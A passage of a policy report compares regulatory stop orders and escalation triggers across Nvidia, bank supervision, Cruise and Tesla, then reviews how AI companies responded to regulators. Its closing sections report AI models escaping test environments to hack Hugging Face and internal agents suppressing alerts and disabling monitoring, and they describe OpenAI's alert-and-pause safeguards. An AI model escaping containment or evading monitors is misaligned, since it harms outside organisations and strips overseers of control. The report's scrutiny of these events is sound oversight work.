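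Nvidia obeyed the rule, but the A800 was still good at training advanced AI, which the government wanted to limit in China. In October 2023 the department replaced the data link test with measures of a chip's total computing performance and its performance relative to its size, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of the fast memory that is useful for running trained models.

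On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Redesigning a product to fall just below a limit is risky if the regulator can suddenly change the limit.

Even so, the strategy had worked until then. The controls reduced the quality of what Nvidia could sell in China, but its revenue there still rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. Those figures include chips that the rules never covered.

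### When a stop order works

| Case | Time from order to changed conduct | Time since the regulator first objected | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Same day | One week | Stopped, then moved its cars to Arizona |
| Cruise, 2023 | At once in California, two days elsewhere | About two months after the request to halve its fleet | Complied |
| Tesla, 2025–26 | Two months | Three and a half years after the first complaints | Dropped the name and sued |
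| Didi, 2021 | Sign-ups stopped at once, but repairs took up to 18 months | Weeks after the reported advice | Complied |
| Nvidia's A100, 2022 | Sales without a licence stopped at once | No earlier public warning | Redesigned the chip within ten weeks |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Sales without a licence stopped at once | No earlier public warning about this chip | Stopped shipping and took a $4.5 billion charge |

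These are prominent cases, so they can't show how often stop orders succeed. They do suggest some conditions that matter.

For a licence or stop order to work, the regulator needs to control something the company cannot do without, such as a car's registration, a place in the app stores or permission to export. It helps if someone other than the company can enforce the order. Police could impound Cruise's cars, whereas the FDA had to rely on vape shops to take down their own web pages. The control must also apply before the company can sell or expand. Juul needed the FDA's permission, but the agency let the company keep selling while it waited, and 23andMe expanded for years while it discussed clearance.

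A clear threshold makes an order quick to enforce, because officials can check a chip's specifications much more easily than its likely uses. But it also lets engineers design right up to the limit. The standard that the DMV applied to Cruise, "an unreasonable risk to the public", is much harder to design around, though it gives officials more room to be unfair or inconsistent. A regulator that prefers a measurable limit must therefore be able to revise it faster than companies can redesign their products. The Commerce Department took about a year to respond to the A800, several times as long as Nvidia had taken to introduce it.

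A stop order works best when the company cannot easily move. Uber needed only a day and a few trucks to move its self-driving cars out of San Francisco. Didi could not leave China without losing its passengers there, and Nvidia could not avoid the export rules by shipping from another American state. A country has some leverage even over a company based abroad if it can block access to its own residents, as Italy did with the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. But this leverage depends on how much the company wants those customers, and it does little for people in other countries.

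### Mistakes, weak review and political pressure

A regulator that acts before a hearing will sometimes stop conduct that was safe. Suppose r is the probability that the conduct is dangerous, H is the harm it would do during an investigation if it is dangerous, and B is the loss from stopping it if it is safe. An immediate stop does more good than harm on average when

rH > (1 − r)B, or r > B / (B + H).

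If the possible harm is four times the possible loss, the regulator should stop the conduct once the chance of danger exceeds 20 percent. In many of these cases, perhaps most, the conduct will turn out to be safe, but stopping it will still have been the right choice on the evidence the regulator had. When a company is growing quickly, the possible harm and the possible loss both rise with every month of investigation. Growth therefore makes a slow investigation more harmful, whichever way the regulator decides, but does not by itself justify a lower standard of proof.

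Regulators can reduce B by stopping only the dangerous part of a business, as the DMV did when it let Cruise continue testing with human drivers. They can also review the order quickly, which limits the losses if it was a mistake. The American government restricted the H20 in April and assured Nvidia three months later that it would grant licences after all, but by then the company had already taken a very large charge.

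Courts may not catch such mistakes in time. Cruise's first appeal would have gone to the director of the department that suspended it, or to the director's representative. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. Tesla got a much fuller hearing, but it could keep using the disputed names while the case went on. A reasonable compromise would be to let the stop take effect immediately and require an independent hearing within weeks. The regulator would have to gather its evidence quickly, and the company could no longer gain by dragging out the case.

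Officials can also use stop orders and licences for purposes other than safety. The CAC accused Didi of violations going back to 2015, yet it removed the app only days after the company listed its shares in New York. The timing suggests that the listing mattered to the regulator at least as much as passengers' data, which Didi may well have mishandled. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. Such a payment does not reduce a risk to national security, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving the sales.

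Political or economic pressure can also make a regulator too lenient. Suspending production at Tesla's Californian car factory for a month would have affected thousands of workers, and few regulators would do that over a product's name. The DMV permanently dropped that suspension and kept only the threat to sales, which was still enough to make Tesla act. The department never publicly tied this gentler treatment to Tesla's importance to California.

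## Should penalties escalate automatically?

California's DMV took more than three years to threaten Tesla's sales, and then shelved half of the punishment its judge had proposed. Lawmakers can remove some of this discretion with an automatic trigger, which requires the regulator to act when a company meets a measurable condition. American banking law has had such triggers since the early 1990s, but they depend on a bank's capital, which tends to fall too late. Neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Signature Bank had set them off before its customers rushed to withdraw their money. Research on polluters suggests that escalating penalties can work very well, although enforcement may suffer if a rule also determines where regulators inspect.

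### Prompt corrective action

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Under prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, federal regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital. Regulators use several measures, the simplest of which is the leverage ratio, or capital divided by total assets. A bank must meet the minimum on every measure to qualify for either of the top two categories.

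| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | At least 4% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
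| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The regulator must generally put the bank into receivership or a similar process within 90 days |

The limit on growth is an automatic version of the caps on N26 and Wells Fargo. An undercapitalized bank generally cannot expand until the regulator accepts its plan, and then only as the plan allows and while its capital ratio is improving. Officials cannot respond with only another warning, but they still have some discretion. For example, they choose among the stronger measures and can postpone a closure if they agree that another approach would work better.

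### Why capital falls late

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital. Half of its assets are long-term bonds, and rising interest rates cut their market value by 12 percent, or $6 billion. If the bank intends to hold the bonds to maturity, accounting rules generally let it ignore this loss, so it still reports a leverage ratio of 8 percent and counts as well capitalized. At market prices, it would have only $2 billion of capital against $94 billion of assets, or 2.1 percent. The loss appears in its accounts when it has to sell the bonds to repay departing depositors, and a plan due in 45 days would then come too late.

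Growth can hide bad loans in a similar way. Suppose 4 percent of a bank's loans go bad two years after the bank makes them. If its loan book doubles every year, the book will be four times as large when those losses appear, so they will amount to only about 1 percent of it. The bank will look safer than a slower-growing rival that lends just as carelessly.

GAO has reported since the 1990s that a bank's capital can lag behind other signs of trouble. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 percent, above average for its size, and Signature's was 10 percent. The FDIC initially estimated that the two banks' failures would cost its insurance fund $22.5 billion.

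### Triggers based on other signs

GAO wants Congress to require early action when a bank shows other signs of danger, such as high interest rate risk, a concentration of assets in one area, or poor management. A regulator can measure the first two, for example by estimating how much value a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points, or by calculating the share of its loans that depend on commercial property. Poor management is harder to measure, so a trigger would probably have to rely on a substitute, such as a low rating or the number of problems the bank has not fixed on time.

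GAO had already asked the regulators to consider such triggers in 2011. They set up a working group, which decided not to recommend a change in the law. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they had not carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. FDIC officials thought the triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures and would cost little to introduce. But they worried that the warning signs from past crises might not apply to future ones, and that the public might see the triggers as limits on lending. By February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal.

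The law already requires the OCC to take additional action against some banks that have grown extraordinarily fast, but only if the regulator has first chosen to ask the bank for a safety plan. Congress gave regulators considerable flexibility over this part of the law in 1994, and they have rarely used the provision to escalate a case. Mandatory escalation is of little use if officials can avoid it by not taking the first step.

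Congress tried again after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to write early-remediation rules for large financial companies by January 2012. The rules had to use forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule that year but never finished it. The rule would have set four levels of intervention, starting with closer supervision. At the second level, a company would have faced limits on growth and on payments to shareholders.

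Federal Reserve officials gave GAO several reasons. They had received many comments on the proposal, they wanted to avoid duplicating other rules, and newer capital and liquidity requirements already covered much of what it would do. They also thought some triggers could backfire. Large banks must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period of heavy withdrawals. If a bank faced punishment as soon as its reserve fell below the minimum, it might refuse to use the reserve in the emergency it was meant for. If restrictions were triggered by a market price, traders who knew the trigger price might have a reason to push the price there.

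These are good objections to liquidity and market triggers. They are much weaker against a trigger based on growth or overdue repairs, since a bank does not need to double in size to survive an emergency and traders cannot easily delay its repairs. GAO also answers that Congress had asked the Federal Reserve to balance such concerns when writing the rule. In May 2025 the Federal Reserve's chair said it would keep assessing its options. GAO treats the unfinished rule as a priority, and according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the Federal Reserve implemented none of the five priority recommendations it received in May 2025.

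### Fixed criteria or judgement?

The Federal Reserve also defends relying on examiners' judgement more generally, arguing that fixed criteria leave them less room to respond to unfamiliar risks. This argument has some merit. A rule written after the 2008 property crash might well have focused on commercial property and overlooked a bank that invested heavily in government bonds and relied on deposits from start-ups.

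GAO's reply draws on a report by the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. According to the report, rules can miss unusual risks, but they secure a minimum level of compliance and make the consequences of a violation more predictable. Supervisors can still use their judgement to act when a bank has broken no specific rule. On this view, a trigger sets the latest point at which a regulator must act, but the regulator can act sooner.

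Clearer instructions may not be enough. Most of the Silicon Valley Bank examiners GAO interviewed said the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures were clear and easy to apply, yet they had not escalated in time. In another case, the Federal Reserve downgraded a large institution in June 2022 and took about ten months to issue an informal enforcement action. In August 2026 its staff told GAO they were still evaluating the escalation criteria.

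As a compromise, the FDIC told examiners in August 2023 to consider an enforcement action whenever a bank had repeated or failed to correct a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who thought escalation was unwarranted had to explain why in writing, and regional managers then decided. Under this instruction, examiners would have had to consider escalating Signature's liquidity problems in 2019, though they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation the expected outcome.

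An examination cycle is also a long time for a fast-growing firm. It normally lasts 12 months, or 18 for many smaller banks. A company that doubles in size every year would be 2.8 times as large after 18 months. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced in September that more banks would qualify for the longer cycle.

A better deadline is hard to choose. GAO analysed all 6,775 concerns that the OCC raised with banks between January 2018 and May 2023. It estimated that banks and examiners closed 72 percent of them within two years and another 12 percent in the third year, while 12 percent stayed open for more than four years. At those rates, a two-year trigger would have applied to about 1,900 concerns and a three-year trigger to about 1,100. Many of the slowest to close involved technology or bank-wide changes, which can take a long time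 even when managers are trying. The OCC's policy is to favour stronger action when a bank has made too little progress after about three years.

Sometimes the regulator causes the delay in closing a finding. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined six findings that came from comparisons of several large banks. Supervisors closed five of them several months after the banks had submitted evidence of their repairs, often because staff waited for the next annual review. Penalties that escalated based only on a finding's age would punish banks for this delay. The escalation clock should stop when a bank submits evidence of its repairs and resume if the repairs are inadequate.

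Officials can also escalate quickly without an automatic trigger. GAO describes a community bank whose financial technology business was becoming riskier. About three months after an annual report raised concerns, the OCC began a special examination. The OCC found two violations of law, took an informal enforcement action and demanded a safety plan. The bank did not carry out the plan and kept expanding the business aggressively, so the OCC moved to a formal action. The regulator used its judgement well, but none of its steps before the formal action stopped the bank from growing.

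### What three studies of enforcement found

These bank cases cannot show whether escalation changes behaviour in general. Better evidence comes from studies of factories and workplaces.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Clean Air Act. The agency classes plants with serious or repeated violations as high-priority violators, which face closer scrutiny and higher fines until they resolve their violations. The economists used records of inspections, violations, fines and investments in pollution control to estimate how much each of these costs a plant, then simulated other policies. They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines.

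This strongly supports escalation. A plant has a reason to fix a small problem before it becomes a high-priority violator, so heavy penalties can work even when the regulator seldom imposes them. But the 164 percent figure comes from a model that assumes managers understand the system and plan ahead.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering about 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, and had to spread the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors. These plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but they were no more likely to face a costly penalty, and their compliance improved only slightly.

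Making detection more certain therefore achieved little when it led only to more warnings. The regulator reserved its serious penalties for extreme polluters, and its inspectors were better at finding them when they chose where to inspect than when visits were random. The economists modeled how the regulator chose its targets and estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

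These results support giving regulators discretion over where to inspect more than discretion over whether to act on what inspectors find. A regulator could let experienced staff choose which companies to examine and still bind itself to escalate when they find a serious violation that the company does not correct. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had found many of the problems that mattered, but the agency failed to act on them.

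Johnson's study of workplace safety shows that publicizing a penalty can improve compliance at other workplaces. The American safety agency generally issued a press release when the fines from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions, so Johnson could compare what happened after fines just above and just below it, where the violations were probably similar. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The cutoff worked much like an automatic trigger, and the press releases cost the agency very little. Bank supervisors cannot get this effect from findings they keep confidential.

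The workplaces and plants in these studies were mostly established businesses, which could not multiply in size or easily move between two inspections. All three results are probably weaker for fast-growing firms. A new company has no history of violations, so a system that punishes repeat offenders penalises it least at the start. If it breaks the rules again two years later, it may be several times as large, and a fixed schedule of fines will not have kept up with its growth. An online company also has no real equivalent of neighbours within five kilometres, and publicity can even attract customers, as it did for Napster.

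None of the three studies directly tests the effect of acting faster. The case for doing so against a growing firm is based on the arithmetic of growth and on histories such as Juul's.

### Fewer findings in 2025 and 2026

American bank regulators have recently moved away from automatic escalation. The narrower standards for findings described in the first section date from October 2025, when the Federal Reserve issued new principles for supervisors and the OCC and the FDIC proposed their rule. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reports that the FDIC told examiners in a December memo to restructure or close findings that did not match the new focus on financial risk. The OCC and FDIC rule took effect on 2 November 2026.

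The rule makes it harder to escalate a case just because a bank has ignored its supervisors. Examiners may still make an informal "supervisory observation" about a weakness that does not justify a formal finding, but they cannot require the bank to respond. Even if the bank ignores the observation at several examinations, they cannot turn it into a finding unless something about the bank or its circumstances has changed. In 2023, by contrast, the FDIC told examiners to consider escalating its lesser recommendations if a bank left them uncorrected. Failing to fix a formal finding is also no longer enough by itself to count as an unsafe practice. As an exception, examiners may issue a formal finding if the FDIC tells a bank to correct a minor violation of law and the bank has not done so by the next visit.

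Supporters of the change told the agencies that too many findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters, and that bank staff spent more and more time satisfying examiners. One argued that supervisors had used private findings to make policy that belonged in public rules. In the Federal Register, the OCC says it expects banks to save more than $100 million a year. Managers may also deal with important findings sooner if examiners send fewer minor ones, as Newell argued about Silicon Valley Bank.

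Opponents argued that supervisors would often be too late if they had to wait until serious harm was likely. They also worried about unlikely but disastrous events, and about banks neglecting controls to improve their financial results. The agencies replied that examiners can issue a finding before harm is likely, as long as they can reasonably expect harm under foreseeable conditions. They said that throughout 2022, for example, examiners could have treated a steep rise in interest rates as foreseeable and issued a finding to a vulnerable bank. A finding then would have been late for Silicon Valley Bank, which had already bought its bonds. The OCC accepts that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but it considers such delays unlikely.

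Some commenters asked the agencies to set a minimum probability of harm, such as 10 or 51 percent. The agencies refused because they thought a number would give a false sense of precision. The rule therefore limits when examiners may act but does not specify when they must. It lowers the threshold for serious harm as a bank becomes larger, riskier or more complex. Rapid growth is not a listed factor, though examiners could probably count it as another financial risk.

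In another change, Federal Reserve supervisors now generally rely on a bank's own internal auditors to test its repairs, unless the auditors have an unsatisfactory rating. This should shorten the delays that Federal Reserve OIG found. But supervisors review the auditors' effectiveness only about once every three years, so the auditors' rating at a fast-growing bank could date from when the bank was much smaller. Federal Reserve OIG suggested considering more frequent reviews.

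### Choosing a trigger that is hard to game

A company that knows which number triggers a penalty has a reason to improve the number instead of its conduct. A trigger for a growing firm could use several indicators, though each has its own weakness.

| Sign | Why it could come early | How a firm might game it | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since the warning | More people are exposed and controls are under strain | Move customers to a sister company, or shrink just before the count | Count the whole group and use daily averages |
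| Overdue repairs | They show how the firm has responded so far | Submit superficial repairs or keep asking for extensions | Test a sample of repairs and limit extensions |
| The same violation again | The first repair probably failed | Change the product slightly so that the violation looks new | Define a repeat by its cause |
| Dependence on one type of customer or asset | One shock could hurt the whole business | Relabel customers or assets | Let the regulator set the categories |
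| Failure of the firm's own safety test | The firm has found the danger itself | Choose easier assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did | Require approval before the assumptions change |
| A growing backlog of complaints or alerts | Controls are falling behind | Close cases without investigating them | Reopen a random sample |

It makes sense for growth to shorten the deadline after a regulator has found a problem, but growth should not bring a penalty by itself, because most growing companies have presumably done nothing wrong. For example, a warned firm could have 12 months to correct a serious violation, or until it has grown by 25 percent, whichever comes first. A firm growing by 10 percent a year would get the full 12 months, while one that doubles every year would get about four. The faster firm could get more time by growing more slowly while it corrected the violation, which would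 also be a good result for the regulator.

The first automatic step should be one the regulator can easily reverse, such as a public notice or a pause in accepting new customers. Mistakes would then do less damage, and officials would have less reason to avoid triggering it. A senior official could waive the step, but only with written reasons and for a fixed period. Fines at later steps would need to scale with the firm's current revenue.

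Regulators can game a trigger as well. If a formal finding starts a countdown to a penalty, an examiner who wants to avoid a fight can call the problem an observation instead, and a manager can delete it from the report. The OCC partly addresses this at its large banks by requiring examiners to record why a proposed finding does not appear in the final letter to the bank.

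## How have AI companies responded to warnings so far?

AI companies have often changed something within weeks of a warning, but most of them were also facing lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of a market. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, its maker, OpenAI, met the Italian regulator's main demands within a month. OpenAI added protections for teenagers after American state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies in 2025, but at least eight states have since sued it. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without a permit for about a year before local officials granted one. In the latest dispute, California took OpenAI to court less than four months after the company disclosed that AI models had left their test environments in 2026.

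### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on the service. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) calls this step unprecedented. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy.

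In April the Garante told OpenAI that, to return, it had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, let people object to this, give a proper legal basis for it, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. It had published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for objections, and made Italian users confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. The Garante gave OpenAI until the autumn to introduce a real age check.

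OpenAI's response in Italy is the clearest case of an AI company complying with a regulator. The demands were specific, and OpenAI had no Italian users until it met them. But the company gave up fairly little, since it kept the models it had already trained on the disputed data.

The Garante had much less success with its fine. In November 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also accused the company of failing to notify it of the breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

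A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the case began but set one up in Ireland during the investigation. EU privacy law normally gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its European base. The ruling also cancelled the media campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, OpenAI's lawyers.

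The block changed ChatGPT in a month. The fine came 19 months after the block, and 16 months later OpenAI owed nothing.

### Attorneys general and chatbots

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies, warning that they would hold them accountable for knowingly harming children. Reporters had recently revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to flirt with minors. Meta had deleted that passage when the reporters asked about it, before the attorneys general sent their letter. A few days after the letter, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers.

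OpenAI's changes are even harder to trace to a warning. The day after the 44 attorneys general wrote, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. On 2 September OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, did not send OpenAI their own letter about children's safety until 5 September. Bonta also supported a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. The bill described unprotected use by children as "a reckless social experiment", according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025), but the governor vetoed it that October.

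Bonta and Jennings had leverage that the other attorneys general lacked. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and both officials had to review the plan because a charity controlled the company. They let it proceed in October 2025 after OpenAI made several commitments, including that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model and that the company would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. But OpenAI probably needed much less from the two states once the restructuring was complete, whereas a drug maker will usually need another FDA approval later.

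Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, made the largest change. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision. Families had also been suing it for a year.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent the industry a more detailed list of demands. They wanted safety tests before release, independent audits, and notices to users who had received harmful answers, and they asked companies to commit by 16 January 2026. Four days after that deadline, OpenAI began estimating users' ages and restricting accounts that seemed to belong to minors, but it had announced this plan in September 2025.

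The changes companies announced in these months mostly limited what minors could do. Public commitments on audits and notices to users are much harder to find. An age limit doesn't affect a company's adult business, so it may have cost less to meet than the other demands.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state accuses them of putting growth ahead of safety and disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

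Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a multistate group. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) lists advertising, user retention, health data, minors and older people among the subpoena's subjects. Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026) reports that the group had 42 members and acted days after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public. The planned share sale gave OpenAI an extra reason to settle the matter.

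Eight states filed suits on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suits show that the states did not regard these changes as enough, but they do not prove that the protections failed, since some of the harm may have happened before OpenAI introduced them.

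### xAI's turbines

xAI powered its first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines that it began running in 2024 without an air permit. It treated them as temporary equipment, and the county health department accepted that such turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. Environmental lawyers photographed the site from the air in spring 2025 and counted 35 turbines.

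In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave formal notice that it intended to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. xAI said it was complying with the law. On 2 July the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. xAI had applied in January, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot have prompted the application, though it may have encouraged the county to decide.

xAI also installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where officials again treated them as temporary. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the idea that large turbines could avoid air permits by being portable.

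Like Uber, xAI started operating without waiting for a permit, relied on a generous reading of the rules, and expanded into a neighbouring state. Its local regulators had accepted that reading, so the company was not defying them, even though its approach looks like a workaround. The strongest warning came from a private organization. The data centre had been operating for about a year when the county issued a permit.

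### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, some of whom appeared to be children. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not prohibit them.

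Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it would stop all users, including those who paid, from using Grok on its platform to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Bonta announced an investigation the same day. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

Bonta's cease-and-desist letter followed on 16 January, too late to have caused the new restrictions. The earlier demands, the two national blocks and the worldwide publicity may all have contributed. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. But reporters who tested Grok around that time could still get sexualised pictures of people even when they told the chatbot that those people had not consented.

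X's first restriction was closer to a workaround than compliance. The second came nine days after Ofcom first contacted the company and addressed the complaint, at least on paper. A regulator that had treated X's announcement as a correction would have closed the case too early.

### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

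OpenAI began making changes before any state wrote to it. In its first announcement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". A week later it said it had deactivated an unreleased model involved in the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the company also restricted some tests of its most capable models immediately after the incident.

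Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman in early August (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They told OpenAI to keep all its records of the incident and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct. They also demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

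On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned training runs of one type remained on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the new safeguards, which OpenAI expected to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent. An automated monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

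OpenAI gave reasons for the pause that did not involve the states, though the states might reasonably claim some credit. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. It had also concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy, which committed it to pausing development at that level of risk. If this account is right, OpenAI's own rule worked somewhat like an automatic trigger, but no outsider could have enforced it, and OpenAI can rewrite the policy.

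Alabama was not satisfied, and its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), describes the investigation as a follow-up to the states' letter. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*, the state wanted details including the names of employees who had raised concerns beforehand, and set a deadline of 14 September. KION reported that on the day of the subpoena, OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities. OpenAI published its findings two days later.

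### California goes to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. He sued on 16 November, 47 days later. That was very fast compared with the seven years the FTC took to go from its first order against Facebook to a penalty, although a lawsuit is only the start of a case.

California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about its safety practices and obstructing the state's investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to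 investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

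Both accounts could be partly true. A company can spend heavily on safer testing to prevent another escape and still contest, or quietly refuse, investigators' demand for a full list of earlier ones. The safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Improved monitoring may have revealed this, or the agents may have got around the new measures.

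California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face incident. If the court instead counted each misled user as a violation by each defendant, a million users would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, probably more important for OpenAI's future conduct, binding orders to change its practices.

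### Does existing law cover testing?

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report certain serious incidents. But the state said the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, says Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

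Bonta's suit relies on older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he does not have to show that SB 53 covers testing. He must still persuade a court that those laws apply to a kind of accident that nobody had in mind when writing them.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before it passed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

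This request fits none of the four responses to a warning, because no official had asked for it. OpenAI may sincerely have concluded that it needed outside rules. The change would also bind its rivals, and Barry and Pollman would expect a company in this position to propose the version that suits it best. The proposed definition would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not a model that disabled its developer's own monitoring without touching anyone else's data.

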